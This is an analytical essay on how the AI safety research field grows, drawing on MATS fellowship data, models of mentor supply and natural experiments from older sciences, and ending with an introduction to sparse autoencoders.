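*How much of ML research is about AI safety* concludes that efforts to help the field should focus on the quality, relevance and long-term impact of existing researchers' work, and on making research more diverse and applicable, "rather than only increasing the raw count of papers and researchers". That may be good advice, but the study's data don't measure quality. The study also left out a score for relevance to catastrophic risk, because language models judged it poorly and even people could disagree about it.

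Extra researchers can add useful work even if their papers are less useful on average. Suppose that only one in ten of the 804 unconnected papers from 2026 was as useful as a typical paper from the safety organisations, and the rest were worthless. They would still add the equivalent of about 80 papers to the organisations' 150, although the good ones would be harder to find.

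## Fellowships: many trainees, few mentors

Safety organisations report a shortage of mentors, and fellowships are a good place to look for it. A fellowship is a fixed-term programme, usually paid, in which newcomers do research under mentors. Its records show how many people applied and how many the mentors could take. MATS has published a good deal about its cohorts since 2022.

### How a place at MATS works

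Applicants to MATS for summer 2026 first chose broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who passed two rounds of screening then applied to streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

The MATS programme runs full time for 10 to 12 weeks. Each fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and can send messages in between. MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows weekly and help them with strategy and obstacles. Fellows present their results at a symposium and can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. About 80% of recent applicants received one. For autumn 2026, MATS (2026) offered $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for compute, plus housing and meals.

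Mentoring takes more time than the hour a week spent meeting each fellow. Mentors also review applications, think up projects, read drafts and answer questions, and most have research of their own to do. Over 12 weeks, a mentor spends 12 hours in individual meetings with a fellow who works 480 hours, and a mentor with four fellows would spend only a tenth of a working week in such meetings.

Mentors have a large say in what fellows work on. One group of streams opens with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some for about a week, then state their preferences. If the field were short of good problems, even mentors would struggle to find projects to offer. These mentors evidently think they have more problems than they can work on themselves, although nobody has checked how valuable the extra ones are.

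*AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) collects the projects on offer at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and describes each one as a bet. On that view, the list of mentors shows which areas senior people are betting on. About 86 people applied to mentor in MATS's winter 2024–25 cohort, of whom 24 worked on interpretability, 18 on oversight and control, 14 on evaluations, and the rest on governance, strategy and the study of agency. Interpretability's share of these applicants, about 28%, is the same as its share of safety papers at the three big conferences. Mentors teach what they know, so a fellowship tends to send newcomers into the areas that already have the most people.

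The work can change while the label stays the same, though. Nanda, who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, now offers projects labelled interpretability that involve only reading a model's written reasoning and intervening on it.

### Applicants, places and mentors

According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, the first full cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. MATS had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, 77 in winter 2024–25 and 120 in summer 2026, when it had 100 mentors. Completed applications also grew, though unevenly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,184 for summer 2024, then 878, 1,454 and 1,296 for the next three cohorts, and 2,210 for summer 2026. About 9% of applicants got a place in winter 2024–25, and fewer than 6% received an offer in summer 2026.

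The number of MATS fellows increased about fourfold between 2022 and 2026, but the number of mentors increased fourteenfold, so fellows per mentor fell from 4.4 to 1.2. The newer mentors probably give less time each, so the lower ratio doesn't show that the shortage has ended. Many of them share projects with a co-mentor, and some attend meetings only as needed. The scarce input is hours of good supervision, and MATS doesn't publish that figure.

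Not everyone who is willing to mentor is good at it. In winter 2024–25, MATS had more would-be mentors than it eventually had fellows, but it still took on fewer mentors and fellows than it had hoped. It chose mentors partly by asking advisers to rate them. In an earlier survey, MATS alumni reported getting the least from mentors with very little time or little mentoring experience. The same survey suggests that other fellows can do part of a mentor's job. 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers.

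The records for summer 2026 show where applicants dropped out. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* has these figures, with duplicate applications removed:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors, after language models had scored their materials | 804 | 36.5% |
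| Drew interest from at least one stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| At least one stream ranked them | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Mentors ranked 63 people whom MATS could not place and put on a waiting list instead. These people are the clearest sign of a shortage of places, since a mentor had looked at their work and was willing to consider supervising them. With room for them, the cohort could have been larger by half.

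The 615 who reached the mentors but didn't get onto any list are harder to interpret. The mentors may have thought them unready. But a mentor with two places has little reason to rank thirty people, so mentors may have stopped ranking before they got to many of the 615.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* estimates that applications could have predicted 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows in three earlier cohorts. The samples were small (55 to 67 fellows each) and exclude everyone MATS rejected. Applications probably separate strong candidates from very weak ones much better than they separate one admitted fellow from another. Scores on a coding test predicted who would get in, but MATS (2026) found almost no correlation between fellows' scores and their mentors' ratings. Some applicants who were narrowly rejected would therefore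 probably have done as well as some who were narrowly admitted.

MATS is a small part of the fellowship system. Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support people entering AI safety, counted more than 20 research fellowships in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish such programmes that year. McAleese's 2025 count found about 620 full-time technical staff at safety organisations. If those staff supervised all the fellows, each of them, even last year's recruits, would have to take on three or four a year. Academics and company researchers outside the count also supervise fellows, and some people attend more than one fellowship, but the imbalance between fellows and mentors is still clear.

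Anthropic's programme shows how quickly a fellowship can grow when one company supplies the money, computing power and mentors. Anthropic announced a pilot for 10 to 15 fellows, and by autumn 2026 it had taken more than 200 since early 2025, for four months each, with about $15,000 a month for compute. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, including studies of unexpected misalignment and of automated research. More than 35% of past cohorts went on to work at Anthropic, so the company benefits from some of the supervision it provides.

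### What alumni figures leave out

Most fellows stay in the field. MATS counts 75% of those who took part before 2026 as working in AI alignment, transparency and security. Its earlier figure, for those who took part before 2025, was 80%. MATS also found that 75% of the 36 fellows in a 2024 extension had published results in some form, such as a paper, a forum post or code.

None of this shows how many would have done the same without MATS. The programme selects able people who are already keen, and 30% of the alumni who answered its survey would have come without a stipend. Such people might well have found another way into the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives a similar figure, around 80%, for several fellowships together, but treats it with caution. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, based on a dataset of about 600 fellows, leaves the questions of retention and the fellowships'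 effect to others.

A comparison with rejected applicants would help, and the waiting list provides an unusually good group. Suppose that 75% of the 126 people with offers work in the field three years later, and 50% of the 63 on the waiting list do. The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.75 × 0.25/126 + 0.5 × 0.5/63) ≈ 0.074,

or about 7 points. One cohort would be enough to detect a difference that large. If 65% of the waiting list stayed in the field, the difference would be only 10 points, and MATS would need to pool several cohorts.

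Even this comparison would have flaws. Mentors presumably ranked the people they most wanted highest, so some of the difference would reflect ability. The comparison could also understate the benefit of fellowships, because people on the waiting list can attend a different one. It would then measure the benefit of MATS over other fellowships rather than the benefit of attending a fellowship at all.

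Comparing individuals also cannot show whether a fellowship adds researchers to the field. If organisations can hire only as many juniors as their senior staff can supervise, a MATS graduate who gets a job may take it from somebody else. The fellowship would then have helped its graduates' careers, and perhaps led to a better hire, without increasing the number of researchers.

### Two rounds of interviews

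Most of the evidence on whether organisations are limited in this way comes from what their managers have told MATS, which interviewed 31 people in early 2024 and 23 in late 2025. The first round distinguished Iterators, who run the experiments, from Connectors, who create new agendas, and Amplifiers, who manage people and communicate results. Organisations mostly wanted Iterators. The second study's explanation is that a typical organisation has one founder with a new agenda and everybody else iterates on it.

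In the second round, MATS Research heard that organisations had money to hire but too few senior people to supervise the recruits. The organisations responded by becoming extremely selective, and preferred people who could work almost alone from the first day. They put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, and less in grades, interviews and even publications.

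A mentor therefore gives a newcomer both training and a credible reference. Someone who taught themselves from Nanda's list of problems could have much of the training but no reference. This may explain why employers complain of a shortage while capable applicants can't find work. The shortage also perpetuates itself, because organisations that hire only independent researchers don't produce any new ones.

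Some larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal headcount rules prevented them, so an extra mentor would not have increased their intake.

The interviewees still wanted Iterators in late 2025, but a majority of the technical organisations thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily work of running experiments. Interviewees also reported that senior engineers got more out of AI tools than juniors, who often accepted badly designed code without noticing. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution over the next two to five years. If they are right, many current trainees are learning the part of the job that will be least valuable.

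All this evidence is testimony, and one person, John Teichman, conducted the 23 interviews, analysed them and wrote the report. MATS trains researchers, so it benefits when employers call fellowships a crucial source of recruits. But the report's main finding is less convenient for MATS, because it implies that the field already has more juniors than it can absorb. The interviewees are biased too. Almost any manager would like to hire experienced people who need no supervision, but that doesn't prove such people would add the most to research.

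Nobody seems to have checked the first study's predictions either. When a reader asked, Teichman replied that MATS had not formally assessed them, but had the impression that the three types still applied and that the emphasis was shifting.

### Is research taste something mentors teach?

Interviewees found research taste, which included setting good priorities, the most essential skill and the hardest to cultivate. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, distinguishes strategic from tactical taste. Strategic taste is choosing a problem, or noticing that an odd result deserves attention. Tactical taste is designing an experiment that separates the possible explanations, and reading its results correctly.

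A short fellowship mainly tests the tactical kind, because the mentor often supplies the strategy. One MATS stream on cybersecurity sets the direction of each project and lets fellows decide how to carry it out. Arthur Conmy, who mentors interpretability projects, values a sense of the right next step but puts more weight on fast execution, because he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work quickly.

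Such arrangements are sensible, but they make a successful summer hard to interpret. Employers told MATS that three months was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. A fellow typically works on one project in that time, so there is one choice of problem to judge, and the mentor had a hand in it. Watching somebody make four such choices would take a year. (Some of the organisations also asked for *shorter* trials, of four weeks, so they could look at four or five times as many candidates. These would show who fits into a team, but hardly who has taste.)

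Observing applicants for longer can reveal promising people whom a paper application misses. Nanda runs his own training and selection process alongside MATS's. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, 14 of his trainees failed the summer 2026 screening on paper, yet mentors ranked 57% of them, compared with 24% of everyone who reached the mentors. Most of those rankings came through Nanda's own process, so they don't independently confirm his judgment.

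Research taste takes a long time to learn partly because feedback is slow. Researchers usually find out within days that an experiment was badly designed, but a badly chosen problem may take months to fail, or may be solved and turn out not to matter. A mentor can tell a learner in five minutes what might otherwise take a summer to find out. This fits with Nanda's 2022 warning that research skill is especially hard to gain without mentorship, and with Olah's view that taste is hard to develop. If they are right, a shortage of taste results largely from a shortage of mentors some years earlier.

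This account assumes that experienced people know which problems are good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that assumption. Anthropic's model Claude wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field judged the proposals. Four of them scored each one, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

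Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose to 68% only for judgements that a researcher had discussed and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues found about 80% agreement for confident judgements where the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

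So these researchers often agreed when one proposal was much better than another, but not on finer distinctions. The test may make taste look weaker than it is, because a single model wrote all the proposals and they may have been very similar. Some of the judges also had little more experience than a MATS graduate. Nor does agreement show that the majority was right, since a judge who disagreed with the rest may have had better taste. Still, a newcomer who treats one mentor's preference between two reasonable projects as the truth is probably learning that mentor's habits as well as good judgement.

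MATS has tried to measure applicants' research taste with an optional exercise, in which 393 of them evaluated an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that mentors ranked 47% of applicants in the top tier of taste scores and 12% of those in the bottom tier. A randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher taste score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. The ordinary score for skills and experience predicted rankings about as well, but the two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Applicants evidently differ in whatever the exercise measures before MATS has taught them anything, and it isn't the same as general research skill.

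The exercise may not measure taste, however. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI tools in it, and their average score equalled that of the top tier. In *TASTE*, the best model agreed with the researchers' clearest preferences only 60% of the time, compared with 77% for other researchers. If applicants can reach the top tier with a chatbot, and chatbots are poor judges of real proposals, the exercise presumably rewards something besides judgement. Mentors may also have used the scores when they drew up their lists, which would make the exercise look more predictive than it was. The most important test is whether high scorers later choose better problems, and there were no data on that when MATS did the analysis in May 2026.

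Taste probably comes partly from differences between people at the start and partly from growth under guidance. Giving fellows the same kind of exercise at the beginning and end of a fellowship would help separate the two. If mentors create taste, the field should protect their time and give each of them few trainees for longer, but if they mostly find people who already have it, the field should give many people short trials at research and see who chooses good problems.

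### How fast can mentors multiply?

If mentors do produce new mentors, the shortage should eventually shrink. A small model with invented numbers shows how long that might take. Suppose each mentor trains 4 people a year, and one in ten of them becomes a mentor three years later. Nobody leaves. If M(t) is the number of mentors in year t, then

M(t) = M(t−1) + 0.4 M(t−3),

where 0.4 is 4 trainees times one tenth. Start with 100 mentors in each of the first three years, before any of their trainees are ready. The following years have 140, 180, 220, 276, 348 and 436 mentors. The growth rate soon settles down, and one can find it by supposing that mentors multiply by a constant factor g each year. Substituting this into the equation gives

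g³ = g² + 0.4,

so g ≈ 1.25. Mentors grow by about 25% a year and double about every three years. The result depends on both the share who become mentors and the delay:

| Share of trainees who become mentors | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 17% | 15% | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 31% | 25% | 20% |
| 1 in 5 | 52% | 41% | 29% |

Doubling the share from one in ten to one in five raises growth from 25% to 41%. Growth less than doubles because the extra mentors still take three years to arrive. Halving the share, or training 2 people per mentor each year instead of 4, cuts growth to 15%. If 10% of mentors leave each year, growth falls from the original 25% to between 18% and 19%.

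In the model, taking on more trainees can also backfire. If each mentor doubles the load to 8 trainees a year, and thinner supervision means that only one in 25 becomes a mentor, the 0.4 falls to 8/25 = 0.32 and growth slows to about 22%. With twice as many trainees, the field would look healthier for the first few years, but it would later have fewer mentors than if the load had stayed at 4.

Completed applications to MATS grew by about 37% a year between summer 2024 and summer 2026. If applications kept growing at that pace and mentors grew by 25% a year, applicants per mentor would rise by about 9% a year.

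The actual number of mentors has grown much faster than any rate in the table. MATS went from 7 mentors to 100 in four years, an average increase of 94% a year. The fellows of 2022 cannot account for most of that, so MATS must have recruited many experienced researchers who had not yet mentored for it. Once most of the willing researchers are mentoring, growth has to come from trainees, as in the model, or from people with experience in other fields.

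### Generalists, and judgement from other fields

Kairos and Constellation argued in 2026 that generalists, such as programme managers, founders and chiefs of staff, had become harder to find than researchers. They also thought that the field was gaining less from each additional researcher, especially those outside the top tenth. Another essay, *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, claims broad consensus that research is not the most neglected career in AI safety, even though almost all entry programmes prepare people for it.

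The evidence resembles that for a shortage of mentors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from anecdotes, that openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Kairos and Constellation also had a similar conflict of interest, since they made their argument while announcing a training programme for generalists. Their claim about falling returns is a judgement, and they did not measure what the latest researchers had added.

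In practice, the two diagnoses overlap. *Talent Constraints* says research managers are particularly hard to find, and points out that they needn't be great researchers. A good manager takes over planning and coordination that a mentor would otherwise do, so hiring one may create places for fellows without adding senior researchers. But a manager can't easily tell when a project isn't worth doing.

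Anthropic is trying to bring in that judgement from outside. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) invited professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and senior engineers to a residency of six weeks to six months, with no background in machine learning required. It argued that as models improve, research depends more and more on the ability to frame an agenda and "judge what is worth doing", and that senior people in other fields often have this already. MATS (2026) had announced a residency in August for up to 30 experienced researchers a year, some of them from other fields, lasting 6 to 24 months. (A third programme, Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, recruits philosophers, economists and lawyers, but mainly to test and improve Claude's reasoning in their own subjects.)

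The pay gives some idea of how scarce the organisations think such people are. Anthropic offers residents the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, and MATS offers them $155,000 to $285,000. A MATS fellow's stipend comes to $60,000 a year. Part of the difference is because fellows get free housing and senior people give up salaries elsewhere. Even so, the organisations would have little reason to pay this much for outside people's judgement if they already had plenty of staff with good judgement.

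The plan depends on taste carrying over from one field to another, and there are no results yet. Tactical taste seems likely to transfer, since a physicist already knows how to rule out a competing explanation. Strategic taste in alignment requires a view of which risks are real and what would reduce them, which a career in physics doesn't provide. Anthropic seems to have planned for this, since its own researchers outline the problems and each resident gets a mentor. The residency will therefore take up some of the field's scarce supervision in its first months. It will make up for this if residents start supervising others well before the three years the model assumes for a fellow.

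## Natural experiments from older sciences

Alignment offers no clean test of what holds it back, because its researchers, mentors, money and public profile all grew together after 2022. In older sciences, politics and sudden deaths have occasionally changed one input and left most of the others alone. Economists call such events natural experiments. They compare researchers whom the event affected strongly with researchers whom it hardly affected:

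effect = (change among the affected) − (change among the rest)

The subtraction removes any change that both groups shared, such as a general rise in publishing. It gives the wrong answer if the event also changed the comparison group, or if the two groups were already on different trends.

### More mathematicians, few new posts

For decades the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and Soviet and Western mathematicians came to specialise in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 on statistics. Few people expected this isolation to end soon. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and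 Doran (2012) studied what happened to the roughly 29,000 mathematicians already working in the United States.

On the headcount claim, the émigrés were close to ideal recruits. They needed no mentor and published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 7 for the Americans. They also brought new ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it before a Soviet visitor helped him. The share of Americans' citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled.

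The Americans whose specialities overlapped with the Soviet ones had the most to gain from these ideas, but also faced the most competition. For each American, Borjas and Doran calculated the correlation r between the fields of that person's earlier papers and the fields of Soviet papers. They estimated that going from r = 0 to r = 1 reduced output from 1992 on by 0.13 papers a year, after allowing for each person's usual productivity, the calendar year and career stage. Over 17 years this comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. But few people were near full overlap. The highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was 0.63, and at r = 0.3 the loss is only about a tenth of average output.

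Young mathematicians suffered most. Among those with less than ten years' experience, full overlap roughly tripled the rate at which people stopped publishing after 1992, compared with no overlap. The quarter of Americans with the most overlap also wrote roughly 15% to 20% fewer highly cited papers. Those who coauthored papers with an émigré avoided this decline but wrote no more highly cited papers than before.

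Borjas and Doran also asked whether American mathematics as a whole gained. They used careers up to 1991 to predict how many papers the Americans would publish in each year from 1992 to 1999.

| Group | Predicted papers a year | Actual papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Americans with the most overlap (a quarter) | 5,062 | 4,015 |
| Americans in the middle (half) | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Americans with the least overlap (a quarter) | 901 | 1,253 |
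| All Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| Soviet émigrés | – | 371 |
| Total | 9,482 | 9,245 |

Hundreds of very able researchers had arrived, but total output hardly changed. The émigrés' papers made up for most of the Americans' shortfall, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. A second calculation, which runs to 2008, gives a gain of 284 papers a year, also within the margin of error.

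Borjas and Doran attribute this to the number of posts, which hardly changed either. Between 1990–91 and 1994–95, full-time faculty in departments that train PhD students rose from 6,008 to 6,147, though the number fell at the leading institutions. Harvard's president and the chair of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in, and all refused. An émigré who got a post therefore usually took one that an American would have had. Some of the displaced Americans moved to universities with more teaching and less research, and others left for fields such as finance.

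When the number of posts is fixed, a newcomer adds only the difference between their own output and that of the person they replace. Suppose a field has 100 posts, each held by someone who writes one paper a year, and five newcomers arrive who would each write two. If the newcomers take five of the existing posts, output rises from 100 papers a year to 105. If universities create five more posts for them, it rises to 110.

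Journals had limited space too, and this affected mathematicians even in countries where few émigrés settled. In the ten countries outside the Soviet Union with the most mathematicians, mathematicians in overlapping specialities lost more where more émigrés arrived, and also where local mathematicians published in the same journals as the rest of the world. The sample is small, but the pattern suggests that competition for both jobs and journal space did some of the damage.

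The weakest part of the study is the prediction. The Americans with the least overlap should have been the least affected, yet they published 39% more papers than predicted. Either the method predicts poorly or these people gained from the upheaval, perhaps because departments shifted resources towards them. If they gained, the comparison overstates the harm to the others. The most exposed group's publication rate also fell in absolute terms, so it seems safe to conclude that they lost some output. The finding that total output did not change is less certain, and it covers only the number of papers, not their value.

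### Fewer professors

Sixty years earlier, Germany lost researchers instead of gaining them. In April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to expel Jews and people it considered politically unreliable from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934 it had dismissed 18% of the country's mathematics professors, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. Some departments, such as Göttingen, lost more than half their staff, while others lost nobody. Most of the vacancies stayed open for years.

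Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) used the dismissals to measure what doctoral students gain from good professors. It covers everyone who earned a mathematics doctorate at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and compares students in departments that lost professors with students in departments that did not. Waldinger measured department quality by the professors' average citations. An increase of one standard deviation in quality raised a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of later becoming a full professor by 10 points. It also added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of about 11 per student. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported that the dismissals harmed students of highly cited supervisors the most.

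These effects are large, and most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once, so they could hardly keep supervising from a distance. But better supervision may not explain all the difference. A famous professor's recommendation can win a student a post without making the student a better researcher, as a mentor's reference does in alignment. The purge also brought fear and disruption to the departments it hit, which could have harmed students even if their own supervisors had stayed.

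The professors who remained seem to have depended much less on the colleagues they lost. *Peer effects in science* (Waldinger, 2012) examined physicists, chemists and mathematicians who stayed in Germany and found no evidence that the quality or number of colleagues in their department affected their productivity, even when they lost outstanding colleagues. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that young researchers depend on their department because they don't yet have a professional network outside it, whereas professors do. The quality of professors' co-authors strongly affects how productive they are.

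The absence of an effect on colleagues could mean that two opposite effects cancelled out. A professor who stayed lost people to talk to but also lost rivals for money, promotion and space in journals. Productivity could therefore stay the same even if colleagues mattered a good deal. Students did not compete with professors in this way, so the result for them is easier to interpret.

### When a leading scientist dies

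Sudden deaths offer a more recent test in a much larger science. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research, and their 5,267 co-authors. They matched nearly all of these co-authors with similar scientists whose eminent co-author had not died. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by journal standing, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

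The decline took three or four years to become statistically significant, which makes grief an unlikely explanation. The loss of a working partner cannot explain much of it either, because the average pair had last published together more than nine years before the death. Co-authors of well-connected stars lost no more than others, and neither did former trainees. Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most, as did co-authors of the most cited stars. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost a source of ideas. A later study, *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, found that the deaths did not change how co-authors' networks of collaborators developed, which also suggests that lost connections did not cause the decline.

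All these co-authors were faculty members, and most ran their own laboratories, so the 5% to 8% does not measure how losing a mentor affects a beginner. The sample also provides little evidence about ordinary scientists, whose deaths might affect their co-authors less.

A leader's death also affects people who never worked with the leader. According to MIT News, the 2008 study suggested that when one circle of researchers shrinks, "another might expand to slowly take its place". Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this with 452 star life scientists who died while still active, 185 of them suddenly. They defined each subfield as one paper from a star's laboratory in the last five years of the star's life, together with the other papers an algorithm found on its topic. They compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142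 similar ones whose star was still alive.

After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had accounted for only about 11% of the papers, so the total rose slightly:

0.11 × (−20.7%) + 0.89 × 8.6% ≈ +5.4%

This is close to the study's direct estimate of 5.2%, which is too imprecise to rule out no change. More strikingly, the extra papers came largely from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. These newcomers worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere and mostly did not cite the star. Their papers were also disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

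The stars had seldom blocked outsiders directly. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels at the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own subfield. The increase in outside work came mainly in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. It was also larger where the star's collaborators had less control over grants and journals, although that evidence is weaker.

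The two studies of stars suggest that a leader gives ideas to nearby researchers and discourages others who have different ideas. They do not show that science would be better off without leaders. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their work in the star's subfield replaced work on other topics, and nobody knows what value that work would have had. A highly cited paper is not necessarily more useful, and the comparison covers only the end of each star's career, after the star had made most of their contribution to the subfield.

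### When a field gets large

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, studied what happens as fields grow, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. Unlike the studies above, theirs did not rely on an outside event that changed who was working in a field. When a field published more papers in a year, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. The list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and a new paper was less likely ever to join it.

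Chu and Evans attribute this to limited attention. A researcher who can read 100 papers a year covers a tenth of a field that publishes 1,000 and a hundredth of one that publishes 10,000. In the larger field, readers fall back on well-known work, and authors relate their papers to it so that reviewers can see where they fit. Good new ideas can then go unnoticed because too few people read them at the same time. The model of research communities described earlier, in which members of a growing field spend more of their time catching up, raises a similar worry.

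This evidence is weaker on cause and effect because fields usually get older as they grow. An older field may have already found its most important results, so the same papers would stay the most cited however many people joined. We also can't tell from citations whether researchers are ignoring better ideas or the famous papers deserve their place.

### What carries over to alignment

The finding about students seems the most likely to apply to alignment, at least in direction. Beginners in any field have few contacts and little experience of choosing problems, and employers in alignment already complain that too few people can supervise them. The size of the effect is probably different. Waldinger's students spent years on a doctorate, while a fellowship lasts about three months, and a beginner experimenting on a small model can often find a mistake within hours. A mentor's help with choosing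 problems should therefore keep more of its value than help with finding mistakes.

Waldinger's result for colleagues suggests that a shortage of senior people would mainly hurt juniors. If an experienced researcher leaves an alignment team, the juniors lose a supervisor, while the other experienced members may carry on much as before. *Superstar Extinction* suggests that close intellectual partners would lose something too. However, a researcher who changes employer may still answer emails, so the loss should be smaller than after a death. The loss should also appear sooner than in medicine, where the delay of three or four years matches the usual length of a grant.

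Whether extra researchers crowd out others depends on whether the number of posts grows. American mathematics departments added about 2% to their faculty in four years, while the counted technical staff of AI safety organisations roughly doubled in three. New arrivals in alignment therefore don't have to replace anybody, and American mathematics is a poor guide to the field as a whole. It is a better guide to junior jobs in organisations where a lack of supervisors limits hiring. The mathematicians' experience also shows that such a limit can waste excellent people as well as weak ones.

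The kind of person who arrives is different as well. Alignment mostly attracts beginners, who need supervision before they can provide it. The new residencies for senior people from other fields are a closer parallel to the Soviet émigrés, and on this point the evidence is encouraging. Borjas and Doran found that students with an émigré adviser went on to publish 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than other students. Good students may have sought out the émigrés, so this is not a clean measure of their teaching. Only about 3% of students had such an adviser, and students of Americans with Soviet-like specialities did worse after 1992. A rough calculation by Borjas and Doran puts the average effect on all students at

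0.03 × 0.23 − 0.97 × 0.09 × 0.43 ≈ −0.03 papers a year,

where 0.09 is the average American adviser's overlap with Soviet research. The loss in the second term came from advisers whose own research had suffered from the competition. Senior newcomers to alignment are less likely to cause such a loss while organisations are still creating posts.

Alignment researchers hardly have to compete for journal pages. Anyone can post a result on the Alignment Forum or as a preprint, and the big machine-learning conferences accept far more papers than they did in 2022. But readers' time is still limited. Borjas and Doran suggest that this may be the more fundamental constraint in any science, since new work has little influence until leading researchers make the effort to absorb it. Open publishing makes the shortage of readers' time worse because it removes one of the filters on new work.

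Alignment is probably too small for its own growth to cause the pattern that Chu and Evans describe. The three big conferences accepted 744 safety papers in 2025, whereas the largest fields in Chu and Evans's data publish tens of thousands a year. But those 744 appeared among more than 12,000 machine learning papers, whose authors compete for many of the same readers. An unusual idea about alignment may therefore be easier to overlook at a large conference than on a small forum, even though many more people attend the conference.

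A subfield's small size doesn't protect it from deference to leaders. The subfields in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* are tiny. One of them, around a paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, contains 72 other papers, far fewer than interpretability has. But famous researchers have evidently not kept outsiders out of AI safety, since most of its recent conference papers come from people with no visible link to the established organisations. The newcomers could still be deferring to leaders less obviously, by working on whatever the field's best-known researchers recommend.

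Azoulay and colleagues point out that control by a few leaders may help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on each other's work. Interpretability is young and still has no agreed standard of evidence, so more deference to its leaders might help. Azoulay and colleagues also expect insiders to take over from a departed leader where research needs expensive equipment. In alignment, that would make outsiders' ideas less likely to be tried in work on the largest models than in work that anybody can do on a small one.

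## Sparse autoencoders: many researchers on one method

From late 2023, interpretability researchers put much of their effort into one method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). By early 2025, some of the same researchers had tested whether it was useful, and much simpler methods did at least as well in most of their tests. SAEs are therefore a good case for studying what extra researchers add when many choose the same problem.

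### One neuron, several meanings

When researchers study a network one neuron at a time, many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In the most famous example, which Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons, so each neuron takes part in several concepts.

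An SAE is meant to recover the separate concepts. It turns the activations x of one layer into a longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The first line is the encoder, in which ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second is the decoder. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a feature, and the matching entry of z gives the feature's strength. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

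loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features and so pushes features that contribute little to zero. λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for a sparser code.

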